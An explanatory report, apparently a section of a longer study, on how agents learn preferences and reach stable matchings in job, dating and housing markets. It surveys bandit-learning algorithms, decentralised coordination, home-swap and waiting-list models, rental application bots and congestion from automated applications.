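A platform can spread exploration over many users by training a shared model, and some evidence suggests that this helps. *Online Dating Recommendations* (Tu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2014) used data from a large dating site to learn users' preferences from their profiles and from whom they messaged. Recommendations that took both sides' preferences into account raised the rate of successful matches by as much as 45%. This is encouraging because the model learned from behaviour the site had already recorded, so no user had to go on a large number of dates to train it. However, a higher match rate does not guarantee stability, since blocking pairs may remain.

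The guarantees above do not cover pooling. In the model of Liu, Mania and Jordan, no agent sees another's rewards, and Pagare and colleagues leave learning across participants to future work. The explore-then-commit formula still allows a rough estimate of what pooling could do. In the 20-by-20 market, each agent needed about 760 trials of each arm. If all 20 players had identical tastes and shared their scores, the market would produce 20 useful scores per round, and exploration would take about 760 rounds instead of 15,200. That is about two years if each round is a daily shift, or 760 years if each round is a year-long job.

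To do better than that, a platform has to pool data across employers as well as workers, for instance by treating all small dental practices in a country as roughly the same option. That would give it plenty of data, but only about the average dental practice and the average receptionist. Hosseini and colleagues' proof that a matching is stable requires every relevant estimate to be within half the preference gap (0.05 here) of the true value. If a particular receptionist's liking for a particular practice differs from the average by more than that, the proof no longer guarantees stability, and adding more users would not change this.

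Pooling answers part of the objection. It can probably remove most of the 20 options before anyone tries them, because some employers are bad for nearly everybody and some jobs are clearly wrong for a given type of worker. The remaining options will tend to look equally good on pooled data. To choose between them, the agent needs information about its own user, and it needs more when the options are closer. But when two options are nearly equal for a user, the user loses very little if the agent picks the wrong one. The platform could sensibly stop learning at that point if nobody else's match depended on the choice, but in the market where p1 barely cared and p2 cared a lot, p2's match depended on p1's choice.

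## Do learning agents reach a stable matching with no one coordinating them?

Learning agents can reach a stable matching without a coordinator, but only under strong assumptions. The best methods need about as many rounds as a platform would, but every agent has to run the same program, and usually they must also follow the same timetable and see everyone's results. These assumptions matter a good deal in practice because most hiring and dating happens without anyone who could assign partners. Learning is also only part of the difficulty, since people who know exactly what they want can still keep breaking up each other's matches.

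### Going round in circles

Donald Knuth showed in 1976 that if one blocking pair after another drop their partners and match, the process can go on forever, though it is the obvious way to reach a stable matching without a platform. *An Experimental Study of Decentralized Matching* (Echenique, Robinson-Cortés and Yariv, 2024) gives an example small enough to follow by hand. Applicant A prefers employer X and applicant B prefers Y, but X prefers B and Y prefers A. Everyone prefers either partner to none. At the start, A works at X, while B and Y are unmatched.

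1. X prefers B, who is free, so X lets A go and hires B.
2. B prefers Y, which is free, so B leaves X for Y.
3. Y prefers A, who is free, so Y lets B go and hires A.
4. A prefers X, which is free, so A leaves Y for X, and the market is back where it started.

The cycle can end at any step, because the two participants without partners could also match with each other. If B and Y do so at the start, both applicants have their first choice and the matching is stable. If each of the two blocking pairs is equally likely to act, the market has a one in two chance of settling at each step and only a one in sixteen chance of completing the cycle once.

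Alvin Roth and John Vande Vate proved in 1990 that, in every market and from any matching, some sequence of blocking pairs leads to a stable matching. Their proof builds up a group with no blocking pair inside it, adding one person at a time. Each newcomer pairs with the best partner in the group who will accept them, and anyone displaced does the same. People on the side receiving these moves only switch to partners they prefer, so the moves stop. If blocking pairs are chosen at random, the market will eventually follow such a sequence to its end, so it reaches a stable matching with probability one.

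Reaching a stable matching through random steps can take a very long time. In 2008, Heiner Ackermann and colleagues constructed markets where the expected number of steps grows exponentially with the number of participants. They also found that the expected time grows only polynomially in markets where a match is worth the same to both partners, if the participant who moves always goes to the best partner available.

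Gonczarowski, Nisan and colleagues (2014) proved in *A Stable Marriage Requires Communication* that there is a limit to how much time participants can save by telling each other what they want. With n participants on each side, any method needs on the order of n² yes-or-no answers about preferences in the worst case, even if it makes random choices or asks cleverer questions. The limit also applies to finding a matching that only shares a large part of its pairs with a stable one.

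The proof relies on a well-known problem in which two people each mark every item on the same long list yes or no, then want to know whether they both marked any item yes. To find out, they have to exchange about as many bits as the list has items. Gonczarowski and colleagues encode this problem, with a list of about n² items, in a market's preferences so that a stable matching would reveal the answer.

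With 1,000 participants on each side, n² is a million answers, or 500 per participant if we ignore the constant. AI agents can send 500 bits in an instant, but someone has to know the answers first, and finding out whether an employer prefers one applicant to another may take two interviews. The worst case may also be unusual. When preferences are random, deferred acceptance needs only about n log n proposals on average, which is roughly 7,000 here.

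### Sixteen students in a market

People seem to do much better than a process that matches blocking pairs at random. Echenique and colleagues put students at UCLA into markets with eight participants on each side, called "foods" and "colors" so that nobody would bring in ideas about jobs or marriage. Each student saw a table of 128 numbers showing what both members of every possible pair would earn. Students could make one offer at a time to anyone on the other side, who had ten seconds to answer. Accepting a new offer cancelled the old match, and the market closed after 30 seconds without an offer.

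| Type of market | Number run | Share that ended stable |
|---|---|---|
| One stable matching | 30 | 90% |
| Two stable partners for most students | 35 | 94% |
| Three stable partners for every student | 20 | 75% |
| Only one side may make offers | 43 | 60% |
| Fifteen students on each side | 12 | 67% |

In the main experiment (the first three rows), 88% of markets ended in a stable matching. They took 46 offers on average and reached their final matching in less than two minutes. The failures were mostly small. In the unstable markets, one student in five could still form a blocking pair, and the average student missed out on about 50 cents.

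The students avoided cycles partly by turning down some offers that would have paid more at that moment. They also took past dealings into account, which the standard models of blocking pairs leave out. When Echenique and colleagues simulated those models, the results did not match the students' behavior.

The students also tended to compromise. In markets where everyone had three stable partners, 12 of the 15 that reached a stable matching ended with every student getting the middle one, and none ended at the best matching for either side. Deferred acceptance always picks one of those extremes, so a platform that replaces free bargaining with it may make one side worse off. The evidence for this is limited, though, because it comes from 20 markets that all used the same preference rankings. In markets where most students had only two stable partners and only one side could make offers, 86%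 of the stable outcomes were that side's best matching.

These results are encouraging about coordination, but they aren't evidence about learning, because every student could see everyone's preferences on the screen. Echenique and colleagues point to experiments by Marina Agranov and colleagues in which side payments and incomplete information made stability hard to achieve.

### Avoiding conflicts

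Now suppose that the players have to learn what each arm is worth to them, while the arms know their own rankings. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *Bandit Learning in Decentralized Matching Markets*, gave the first upper confidence bound method for this case that needs no platform. After each round, every agent sees which player won each arm. It then chooses its next proposal as follows:

1. With a fixed probability λ, it repeats its last proposal.
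2. Otherwise, it rules out every arm that went to a player whom the arm prefers to its own.
3. It proposes to whichever remaining arm has the highest UCB score.

Ruling out arms makes sense because a player who won an arm last round will probably try it again. An agent needs to know which players rank above its own for each arm, but it can learn this by first assuming that its player ranks first for every arm and correcting that after each lost conflict.

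The random repeats look wasteful, but without them the agents can get stuck. Take two players who both prefer a1 to a2. Arm a1 prefers p1 and arm a2 prefers p2, so the stable matching is p1 with a1 and p2 with a2. If both happen to start at a1 and nobody ever repeats, this happens:

| Round | p1 tries | p2 tries | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1 | a1 | p1 |
| 2 | a2 | a2 | p2 |
| 3 | a1 | a1 | p1 |
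| 4 | a2 | a2 | p2 |

After round 1, p2 has to rule out a1 and goes to a2. But p1 has never matched with a2, so its uncertainty bonus for a2 is infinite and it goes to a2 as well. Arm a2 accepts p2, p1 learns nothing about a2, and in round 3 the roles are reversed. Each player loses every other round for as long as the market runs. The loop would end as soon as p1 repeated a1 while p2 moved to a2.

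Liu and colleagues proved that pessimal regret under this rule grows no faster than (log T)². But the bound also contains the factor (1/ε)^(N⁴ + 1), where N is the number of players and ε = (1 − λ)λ^(N−1). With three players and the λ that minimizes it, this factor is about 10⁶⁸.

The number is huge because the proof relies on the agents following one exact route to a stable matching by luck. An older theorem by Hernán Abeledo and Uriel Rothblum guarantees that such a route exists, with at most N⁴ blocking pairs acting one after another. At each step, the right player has to move while everybody else repeats, which has a probability of at least ε, and this has to happen up to N⁴ times in a row.

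Agents don't need to follow one particular route, so the actual time should be far shorter. In simulations with 5 to 20 players and random preferences, larger markets took longer to settle, but the time grew much more slowly than exponentially. However, these markets were easy because the gap between neighbouring arms was as large as the standard deviation of the noise. With scores between 0 and 1 and a gap of 0.1, the standard deviation can be five times the gap, and an agent would need up to 25 times as many samples to tell two arms apart.

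### Taking turns, then proposing

Kong and Li (2023), in *Player-optimal Stable Regret for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets*, removed the exponential factor by having the agents follow a joint plan. Nobody directs the agents, but they signal to each other through their proposals.

1. **Numbering.** For N rounds, every player without a number proposes to arm a1. The one it accepts in round t takes number t and proposes to a2 from then on.
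2. **Exploring in turn.** The players rotate through the arms, each starting from the place its number gives it, so no two of them meet. They do this in blocks of 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on.
3. **Checking.** After each block comes a single round in which a player proposes to the arm with its own number if its agent is sure of the player's top N arms, and otherwise proposes to nobody. Everyone can see the result. Once all N players have a match, they know that everybody is ready.
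4. **Proposing.** Each player goes down its list, moving on whenever an arm rejects it. This is deferred acceptance played out in real proposals, and it takes at most N² rounds.

The numbering and the proposing take few rounds, so exploration accounts for nearly all the regret. Each player's optimal regret is of order K log T/Δ², where K is the number of arms. This is the same order as for explore-then-commit on a platform. The agents don't need to know Δ beforehand, but they do need to know T. Δ covers only each player's N + 1 best arms, because no player has to go past place N on its list.

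In theory, then, agents do almost as well without a platform as with one, but the number of rounds is no more realistic. For the 20-by-20 market in the previous section, the formula gives 18,400 rounds without its constant, the same as explore-then-commit, and 3.5 million with the constant.

The check in step 3 also fails if one player likes two of its top arms equally. Its agent will never be sure which comes first, so all the other players will keep exploring. Employers often find two candidates about equally good. *Bandit Learning in Matching Markets with Indifference* (Kong, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that tolerates ties. Its regret is of order NK log T/Δ², where Δ is now the smallest nonzero gap.

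### Markets with only one stable matching

Agents need less of this signalling when the preferences leave only one possible stable matching. The simplest case is a *shared ranking*, where all arms rank the players in the same order, as landlords might if they all went by credit score. The top player can have any arm, so it takes its favourite. The second takes its favourite among the rest, and so on down the ranking, a procedure economists call serial dictatorship.

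This lets agents learn from the top down. No one can displace the top player, so its agent faces an ordinary bandit problem, and so does the second player's agent as long as it avoids the arm the top player is using. In Wang and Li (2025), *Optimal Analysis for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets with Serial Dictatorship*, each player's regret is of order N log T/Δ² + K log T/Δ. With 5 employers, 1,000 freelancers and a gap of 0.1, that is about a tenth of K log T/Δ², again ignoring constants. However, these agents still signal to each other. When a player's choice of arm changes, it proposes to every arm in turn, and the others learn of the change from the collisions.

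*α-reducible* markets are more general. In these markets, any group with at least one participant from each side contains a player and an arm who are each other's favourite within that group. For example, if workers and employers care only about the length of the commute, the worker and employer with the shortest commute between them are each other's first choice, so they will match and stay matched. The same is then true of the closest pair among the rest, and so on, so there is only one stable matching. The three-by-three example in the first section is not α-reducible, because every applicant's favourite employer ranks that applicant last.

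A player and an arm that are each other's favourites can find each other without any signals, since the arm never rejects the player. After they settle, the other players notice only that the arm keeps rejecting them, and their agents learn to try other arms. *A Survey on Bandit Learning in Matching Markets* credits Chinmay Maheshwari and colleagues with a method for these markets in which agents don't communicate at all. The method's regret grows like log T, but Kong and Li point out that the constant multiplying log T can grow exponentially with the number of players.

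Given enough time, agents can reach a stable matching in any kind of market even without communicating. In Shah, Ferguson and Marden (2024), *Learning Optimal Stable Matches in Decentralized Markets with Unknown Preferences*, an agent sees only its own rewards and does not need to know that other players exist. It mostly repeats its current choice and occasionally tries another. If its reward falls and stays down for a second round, it gives up its choice and stays unmatched, apart from rare new attempts. If every agent follows this rule, after enough rounds the market is in the stable matching that is best for the players, with a probability as close to one as you like.

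Shah and colleagues give no bound on how long the agents must learn, and they assume that rewards contain no noise. In their simulation with three players and three arms, the share of runs in a stable matching took up to 10,000 rounds to level off. The share in the best stable matching was still rising after that.

### Paying for other people's exploration

Abishek Sankararaman and colleagues proved that some of the regret is unavoidable. *A Survey on Bandit Learning in Matching Markets* gives their lower bound as order max(N log T/Δ², K log T/Δ), where the two terms have different causes.

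Suppose all arms rank the players alike, every player's stable partner is its favourite arm, and p5 comes fifth in the ranking. p5's agent has to try the other arms to confirm that they are worse. If an arm is worse by Δ, this takes about log T/Δ² tries. Each try loses Δ, so the total loss is about log T/Δ per arm, or K log T/Δ for K arms.

But p1 to p4 also have to find out whether they would prefer p5's favourite arm to their own. If it is worse than their own by only Δ, each of them needs about log T/Δ² tries as well. They outrank p5, so every try takes the arm away from p5 for a round. In that round, p5 gets nothing if it proposes to the arm anyway, and its second choice at best if it proposes elsewhere. Either way, p5's loss depends on how much it likes the arm and doesn't shrink with Δ. With N players, p5's total loss is on the order of N log T/Δ².

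When gaps are small, collisions add more regret than the player's own exploration, unless there are far more arms than players. A better agent would not spare p5 this regret, because even if p5 knew its own tastes perfectly from the start, it would still lose its favourite arm whenever a higher-ranked player's agent tried it. Wang and Li's method has regret of the same order as this lower bound, so in markets with a shared ranking, a new method could improve little except the constants.

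### When both sides are learning

So far, an arm has rejected a proposer only when it had one it liked better. If the arms are learning too, an arm may also reject a proposer because it is mistaken about which it prefers or is trying out another.

In *Converging to Stability in Two-Sided Bandits*, Pokharel and Das (2023) have each agent estimate the value of every arm and the probability of winning that arm from whoever had it last. Both estimates start optimistically high, and the agent proposes to the arm with the highest product of the two. Each arm accepts the proposer that currently looks best to it.

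With ten participants on each side, the markets became stable in all 1,000 simulated runs, whether or not the players' tastes were alike. Similar tastes caused more conflicts early on and slowed the UCB version. A version with *Thompson sampling*, which replaces the bonus with a random draw from the values that still seem plausible, was faster and did not have this problem. Pokharel and Das have a proof only for the easier case in which the arms know their own preferences but keep them private.

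In *Decentralized Two-Sided Bandit Learning in Matching Market*, Zhang and Fang (2024) prove a regret bound of order log T when both sides are learning. Agents don't have to see who won the other arms.

### People who come and go

Most of this theory also assumes that the same people stay in the market and keep the same preferences. Departures are a problem because the remaining agents can miss them. Take again the two players who both prefer a1, and suppose they have reached the stable matching, p1 with a1 and p2 with a2, when p1 leaves the market. Player p2 could now have a1, but p2's agent sees no difference because a2 still accepts p2. The agent can only find out by trying a1, and if p1 has not left, both p2 and a2 go unmatched that round.

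Chen, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Decentralized Dynamic Stable Matching*, study how often agents should rerun deferred acceptance when nobody announces arrivals or departures. The agents have no common clock, and each sees only whether an arm accepted its own proposal. They alternate between running deferred acceptance and repeating the result. Each period of repeating can last a little more than twice the time between the agent's last two runs, so agents rerun deferred acceptance less and less often in a quiet market.

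If the players know their preferences, the number of rounds spent outside the players' best stable matching is of order t\* + K² log T, where t\* is the time of the last arrival or departure. If both sides are still learning, the number is of order t\* + K⁴ log T/Δ². Chen and colleagues also proved that no method that recovers from changes as quickly as theirs can avoid the log T factor.

The t\* makes this guarantee weaker than it looks. The guarantee doesn't apply while people keep coming and going, as they always do in a job market. Recovery time can also grow in proportion to the market's age, because checks are rare in an old, quiet market. With 20 arms, a single run of deferred acceptance takes 501 rounds.

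Preferences can change, as well as the people in the market. Kong and Li mention work by Avishek Ghosh and colleagues in which the players' preferences drift slowly, though all arms have to rank the players alike. Exploring once and then committing works poorly when preferences drift, because the agent's ranking goes out of date. An agent would have to give more weight to recent rewards and keep exploring for as long as preferences keep changing, which means more collisions for everyone else.

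### What rival companies' agents would have to share

| Method | Markets covered | What an agent sees | What it finds | Order of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict-avoiding UCB, Liu and colleagues | any | every arm's winner | some stable matching | exponential in a power of N |
| Taking turns, Kong and Li | any without ties | every arm's winner | players' best stable matching | K log T/Δ² |
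| Top-down learning, Wang and Li | shared ranking | every arm's winner | the only stable matching | N log T/Δ² + K log T/Δ |
| Trial and error, Shah and colleagues | any, if rewards have no noise | its own rewards | players' best, with high probability | none |
| Value times chance of winning, Pokharel and Das | both sides learning | every arm's winner | a stable matching, in simulations | none |
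| Deferred acceptance and repeats, Chen and colleagues | both sides learning, people come and go | its own acceptances, rejections and rewards | players' best stable matching | t\* + K⁴ log T/Δ² |

All of these methods assume that every agent follows the same rule. If LinkedIn, Jack & Jill and a dozen other companies had agents looking for matches among the same people, a single agent not programmed for Kong and Li's checking round could keep all the others exploring forever. Under the same plan, an agent that arrived late would have no number. Companies may also not want to follow a common rule, and Liu and colleagues give an example in which one agent gains by deviating from their method.

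It is reasonable to assume that outcomes are visible on a site like Upwork, where freelancers' profiles list their past work. Dating outcomes are private, and news that somebody got a job may come out months later or never. Even an agent's own rejections are hard to interpret. An applicant who hears nothing can't tell whether the employer hired somebody better, withdrew the job or never opened the application, and most of these methods depend on knowing which happened.

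Signalling through proposals seems even less realistic. An agent would have to apply for jobs its user doesn't want to signal to rival agents, and a human recruiter might have to read those applications. If the players are employers, taking turns means agreeing not to approach the same worker at the same time. Competition authorities might well object, since many countries restrict agreements between employers not to compete for staff.

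A single company that ran everybody's agents could meet nearly all of these conditions. But it could also collect the rankings and run deferred acceptance itself, so it would hardly need a decentralised method. The guarantees would be most useful to agents from different companies, which are the least likely to satisfy the assumptions. An open standard for agents might settle the protocol and the timetable, but it would not make the outcomes visible or provide the thousands of rounds that most of the methods need. Language-model agents could perhaps do without a fixed protocol by bargaining freely, as the students did, though the students could see everyone's preferences.

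## How does learning work when homes are exchanged or allocated?

Housing involves three matching problems, and an agent has to learn something different in each. People who want to swap homes need to learn which of the other homes they would like. People on a waiting list for social housing mostly need to learn how long a better offer would take. Private renters also need to learn which landlords would accept them. Only private renting is fully two-sided, because a household that swaps has little reason to care who moves into its old home, and a housing authority follows priority rules instead of picking the tenants it likes best.

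### Swapping homes

Suppose four people each have a home and would consider a swap.

| Owner | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben's | her own | Chloe's | Dan's |
| Ben | Chloe's | his own | Ana's | Dan's |
| Chloe | Ana's | Dan's | her own | Ben's |
| Dan | Ana's | Chloe's | his own | Ben's |

Chloe and Dan are the only two who could both gain from a direct swap. If they swap, all four have their second choice. But Ana, Ben and Chloe could all get their first choice without Dan if Ana moves to Ben's home, Ben to Chloe's and Chloe to Ana's.

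A group of owners *blocks* an allocation if they can trade their own homes among themselves so that none of them loses and at least one gains. The *core* is the set of allocations that no group can block. It does for swaps what stability does for two-sided markets, except that the group can be of any size. *Top trading cycles*, which Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf described in 1974, finds an allocation in the core:

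1. Every owner points to the home they like best among those still available.
2. At least one cycle must form, because each owner points to a home and there are finitely many of them. An owner who points to their own home is a cycle of one.
3. Everyone in a cycle takes the home they point to and leaves.
4. The remaining owners repeat these steps.

Ana, Ben and Chloe form a cycle in the first round. Dan points to Ana's home, but nobody points to his, so he keeps it, which is his third choice. The core protects people from trades they would regret, but it does little for someone whose home nobody else wants.

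If nobody's preferences have ties, the core contains exactly one allocation. The owners in a first-round cycle can give each other their first choices, so they would block any allocation in which one of them got something else. The others in the cycle may already have their first choices, but a group can block as long as one member gains and none loses. Once those homes are gone, the same argument applies to the second round, and so on. Top trading cycles is also strategy-proof for owners who know what they want, although language-model agents may still misreport.

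### Learning which home is better

*Bandit Learning in Housing Markets* (Lin, 2025) studies owners who don't know their own preferences. Each of N owners starts with one home, and in every round each owner's agent requests one home, which may be the owner's own. If only one agent requests a home, that agent's owner spends the round there and gets a noisy score. If two or more request the same home, they collide, so none of their owners gets it and all of them score zero. A home has no preferences, so it can't accept the proposer it likes best, as an arm did in the two-sided models.

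*Core regret* measures an owner's loss. It works like stable regret but compares the owner's scores with the value of the home they would get in the core. Because the core contains only one allocation, core regret has no separate optimal and pessimal versions.

Lin's method for agents without a coordinator has two phases. The first is much like Kong and Li's, in which owners take turns trying the homes and signal after each block of rounds. In Lin's method, they signal by colliding deliberately. Every owner whose agent is sure of its full ranking requests home 1, then home 2, and so on. Only a home's owner sees who asked for it, and an owner who counts N requests knows that everybody is ready.

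The second phase plays out top trading cycles through requests. Ana, who has the lowest number, requests Ben's home. Ben then requests Chloe's, and Chloe requests Ana's, which closes the cycle. The three keep those homes for good, and the lowest-numbered owner left starts the next chain. This phase takes at most N² rounds, so nearly all the regret comes from the first. Over T rounds, each owner's regret is at most

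192N log T/Δ² + N log(192N log T/Δ²) + 3N²,

multiplied by the most that owner can lose in a round, which is at most 1. The order is N log T/Δ².

Δ is the smallest gap in value between two homes ranked next to each other in anyone's ranking, including homes that nobody will end up with. Ben would rather keep his own home than take Ana's or Dan's, but his agent still has to learn which of those two he prefers, and the other three cannot start trading until it does. Owners also start without knowing the value of the home they already live in, and have to learn it.

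Better agents could avoid only some of this waste. Lin proves a lower bound of the same order using a market in which one big cycle gives everybody their first choice. One owner values her favourite home at 0.5 and every other home at 0.25. The other N − 1 owners value their favourites at 0.5 and everything else at 0.5 − Δ. Each of them needs on the order of log T/Δ² stays in the first owner's favourite home to make sure that it isn't better than their own favourite. She loses at least 0.25 each time, so her total loss is of order N log T/Δ² even if her own agent makes no mistakes. Any owner can be in her position, whereas the shared ranking in the last section protected the player at the top from such losses.

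If there is a platform, it can run top trading cycles every round on the agents' UCB rankings. Nobody needs to know T in advance, and agents correct their mistakes more reliably than under deferred acceptance. Suppose Ana's agent overrates her own home and ranks it first. Ana stays put, Chloe and Dan swap, and Ben gets his second choice even though his agent ranked every home correctly. But Ana spends each of these rounds in the home her agent overrates, so that home's UCB bonus shrinks until the ranking changes. Any mistake that keeps the market out of the core produces data this way, because at least one owner in the blocking group must be living in a home that their agent overrates.

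Lin also gives a bound of order N log T/Δ² for this method. But the proof appears to count only the rounds that an owner's own agent spoils, and Ben's loss came from Ana's agent. Counting every agent's mistakes, as Liu and colleagues did for deferred acceptance, gives N² log T/Δ².

### Trial stays and viewings

With four homes, a gap of 0.2 and 1,000 rounds, N log T/Δ² is about 690, and the full bound for the method without a coordinator is about 133,000. If each round is a week's stay, 690 rounds would take more than 13 years.

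Lin argues that people can learn through short, repeated interactions, and gives home visits as an example. A viewing would be more practical than a week's stay, but it doesn't fit the model well, because ten people can view a flat on the same afternoon without their requests blocking each other, and nobody gives up a night in a better home to attend. Viewings are closer to the free interviews in the work of Mirfakhar and colleagues, and share their weakness that even repeated visits on sunny afternoons won't reveal problems such as winter damp or late-night noise from a bar downstairs.

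The model seems to fit regular holiday-home exchanges much better than permanent swaps, since people on a holiday exchange live in a place for a week and then go home. For a permanent swap, an agent could learn more from previous tenants, and it would know the rent, size and location before anyone moved.

The theory also requires everyone to start with a home. Social housing normally has vacant homes and newcomers with nothing to trade. The core may then contain more than one allocation, a case Lin leaves open.

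### Waiting for social housing

An applicant for social housing may know that they want a ground-floor flat. If the authority offers them a fourth-floor flat, whether they should take it depends on how long they would have to wait for one on the ground floor.

*Dynamic Matching in Overloaded Waiting Lists* (Leshno, 2022) models this choice with two kinds of home that arrive at random and a list that never runs out of applicants. The authority offers each home to the person at the front. Anyone who declines keeps their place, and the offer passes to the next person. Since each new home ends one person's wait, total waiting time is the same whoever accepts, as long as somebody does. The only possible loss is therefore from people taking the kind of home they like less.

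Suppose one home becomes available each month and is equally likely to be on the ground floor or higher up. Applicants who want the ground floor will wait up to 13 extra months for it. A ground-floor flat becomes available every two months on average, so the first person waiting for one expects to wait 2 months, the second 4, and the sixth 12. The seventh would expect to wait 14 months, so they take a fourth-floor flat instead, though someone further down the list may have wanted it.

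Waiting times therefore work rather like prices. A long wait for a popular kind of home puts off people who don't have a strong preference, which is useful if that kind is always scarce. But queues also grow by chance. Even if applicants are evenly split between ground-floor and upper-floor flats, several who want the ground floor may come up in a row while only upper-floor flats are available. Some of them will then give up waiting, even though the shortage is temporary.

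Leshno recommends letting people who decline a home join a pool for the kind they want, and drawing at random from that pool when such a home becomes available. Someone who joins a large pool may then be drawn soon, and someone who joins a small one may be passed over for people who join later, so expected waits vary less and fewer people settle for the wrong home. Many housing authorities discourage applicants from declining offers, but Leshno's analysis suggests that they should encourage it when the list is long.

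The size of the list also matters. Ashlagi, Leshno and colleagues (2022) describe waiting times as prices that rise when someone joins a queue and fall when a home arrives. The slides *Inefficiencies and Congestion in Waiting Lists* compare this to stochastic gradient descent, which trains neural networks in small steps, and bound the loss from fluctuations by an amount that depends on the step size. In the example, each extra person adds two months to the next person's wait. If ten times as many homes arrived, each extra person would add about six days, and chance would matter much less. This seems a good reason to merge small waiting lists.

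The bandit methods wouldn't help an applicant's agent much here, because the applicant accepts a home once and then leaves. The agent would have to learn from other people's offers. A company with thousands of users on the same list could probably estimate waits well, which would benefit its users, but the effect on everybody else is less clear. One of Leshno's remedies is to tell applicants only whether to wait or accept, so that they don't react to every random shortage. Agents that worked out the current queue from pooled data would undo this remedy. Leshno accepts that there are good reasons, outside the model, to give applicants current information.

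### Replying to private landlords

The German property site ImmoScout24 now has "waiting lists" for private rentals. Renters can register interest in a home before it is advertised, but the owner still chooses the tenant (ImmoScout24, 2026). The lists are therefore not queues in Leshno's sense.

Software that replies to listings has existed for years. Schöll's *Wohnungsbot* (2019) presented an open-source program that searched for flats in Berlin and applied for them automatically. It is much harder to establish how many people use such tools. ClearPath's *ImmoScout24 Apply Bot*, a vendor's undated page, offers applications from $199 per thousand and lists 61 users in total, three of them active in the past month. Berliner Morgenpost's *Wohnungssuche per App* (2026), which reads like an advertisement, reports more than 40,000 downloads of Immobot, an app that monitors the big property sites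 and alerts users to new listings within seconds, but this figure doesn't show how many people automate their applications. Bitkom's *Zwischen Klick und Klingel* (2025), a survey from late summer 2025, found that only 2% of Germans who had looked for a home in the previous five years had tried an AI chatbot for it. That is about eight of the 402 people asked, and many of them had searched before chatbots worked well, so current use is probably higher.

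The Netherlands has good figures on how many replies homes receive, but not on who or what sent them. Pararius' *Crushing demand leaves renters without options* (2025) gives the average number of replies per home in the first quarter of 2025.

| City | Rent-regulated homes | Unregulated homes |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 425 | 45 |
| Utrecht | 430 | 58 |
| Rotterdam | 456 | 74 |
| The Hague | 308 | 60 |
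| Eindhoven | 271 | 64 |

Nationally, replies per regulated home rose from 56 to 115 in a year. The number of such homes on offer fell by 12.7%, which alone would have raised replies per home by only about 15%. The rest of the rise could come from more people searching, each person replying more often, or software. However, a program can reply to an expensive flat as easily as to a cheap one, so the gap between the two columns is much more likely to come from price. By the last quarter of 2025, Pararius counted 31 replies per unregulated home, fewer than in earlier quarters, so a general surge in automated replies seems unlikely, at least up to then.

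If landlords read only the first few replies, as the Immobot article claims, an agent gains more from replying quickly than from finding a home that suits its user. Berlin's public landlords have largely removed that advantage. The landlord HOWOGE reports that it often gets several hundred enquiries per flat and picks people for viewings at random, according to the city government's answer to a parliamentary question (Laatsch, *Nur das Los entscheidet?*, 2025). Another public landlord, degewo, has since 2020 given every eligible applicant the same chance of a viewing, regardless of when they applied. Immobot still sends its users instant alerts for degewo flats.

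A random draw also changes what an agent can learn. If the agent records every unanswered application as a rejection, it may conclude that degewo is less willing to rent to its user, when the user only lost a lottery. It makes sense to enter as many lotteries as possible, and software can do this with almost no effort, so a draw does not reduce the number of enquiries.

Bisaha (2026), in *Chatbots are becoming a new reality for renters*, reports that American landlords use chatbots to deal with tenants, which is different from using them to choose tenants. *San Francisco Renters Deploy AI Agents in a Desperate Apartment Hunt* (San Francisco Focal, 2026) describes renters' agents booking viewings while landlords' bots vet the applicants. That would put software on both sides of the market, but a single story from a little-known local site is weak evidence that this is common.

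Screening software can harm applicants. Haufe's *AGG*, a German article from August 2026, reports that the US firm SafeRent paid $2.3 million in 2024 over a score that disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Germany's federal anti-discrimination agency handled nearly 500 housing cases in 2025, but it doesn't record what technology was used, so its figures can't show how often software rejected an applicant.

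## Why do matching markets become congested, and do AI agents make it worse?

Some Dutch rental homes draw hundreds of replies, far more than most landlords would read. A market is *congested* when more proposals arrive than the receiving side can evaluate in time. Congestion can arise even when every agent knows exactly what its user wants, unlike collisions between exploring agents, which come from ignorance. AI agents probably make congestion worse when they make applying easier without speeding up reading. But agents can also read applications, and they can answer an offer faster than a person can. So far, there is much stronger evidence that AI has made applications less informative than that it has caused the rise in their number.

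### A hundred seekers and a hundred employers

Suppose 100 job seekers apply to 100 employers, each with one job and time to read 10 applications. Applications are spread evenly across employers, and an employer who receives more than 10 reads a random 10 of them.

| Everyone sends | Each employer receives | Share read | Applications read per seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 20% | 10 |
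| 100 | 100 | 10% | 10 |

The employers can read 1,000 applications in total, so the 100 seekers get an average of 10 read each, however many they send. But a seeker who sends more than the others gets more read. If 99 seekers send 50 applications each and one sends 100, that one gets about 20 read, and the others' average falls to about 9.9. Every seeker has the same reason to send more, and once they all send 100, the average is 10 again for everyone.

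Job seekers are also worse off when everyone sends 50 applications than when everyone sent 10. When everyone sent 10, employers read every application, so seekers decided which employers would consider them. If their agents apply in order of preference and everyone sends 50, the average employer who reads a seeker's application is that seeker's 25th or 26th choice instead of the fifth or sixth. Employers are worse off too, because the ten applications each one reads come mostly from people who would rather work elsewhere. No seeker can fix this alone, since one who went back to 10 applications while the others kept sending 50 would get only two read.

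The work involved normally stops people from sending 100 applications, which would take 50 hours at half an hour each. An agent does most of that work, so people have much less reason to limit how many they send.

### Bottlenecks in making offers

A market can also become congested after employers have read every application. The American market for clinical psychologists used to fill about 2,000 internships and postdoctoral posts a year by telephone, between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m. on one Monday in February. *Turnaround Time and Bottlenecks in Market Clearing* (Roth and Xing, 1997) showed why seven hours was too short. The market used deferred acceptance, with employers making the offers. Interviews were over and everyone was waiting by the phone, so Roth and Xing estimated that a rejection took about one minute and a new offer about five.

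In a simulation with 200 students, 50 employers with four posts each, and no deadline, the phone calls took more than 18 hours on average to reach a stable matching. Many employers could call at once in the first hour, and about 90% of students had an offer by the end of it. After that, most employers had to wait for a rejection before they could make another offer. From about the eighth hour, there was only one call at a time in the whole market, with 137 of the 882 offers still to come. After seven hours, when the real market would have closed, fewer than 2% of students had no offer, but 16% had not yet received the one they would finally accept.

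Employers responded by avoiding candidates who might keep them waiting. Roth and Xing watched one programme with five posts make its first offers to the candidates it ranked 1, 2, 3, 5 and 12, because the last three had said they would accept at once. By 9:21 it had hired numbers 3, 5, 8, 10 and 12, and it never made an offer to number 4. The psychologists moved to a computerised match in the 1998–99 academic year.

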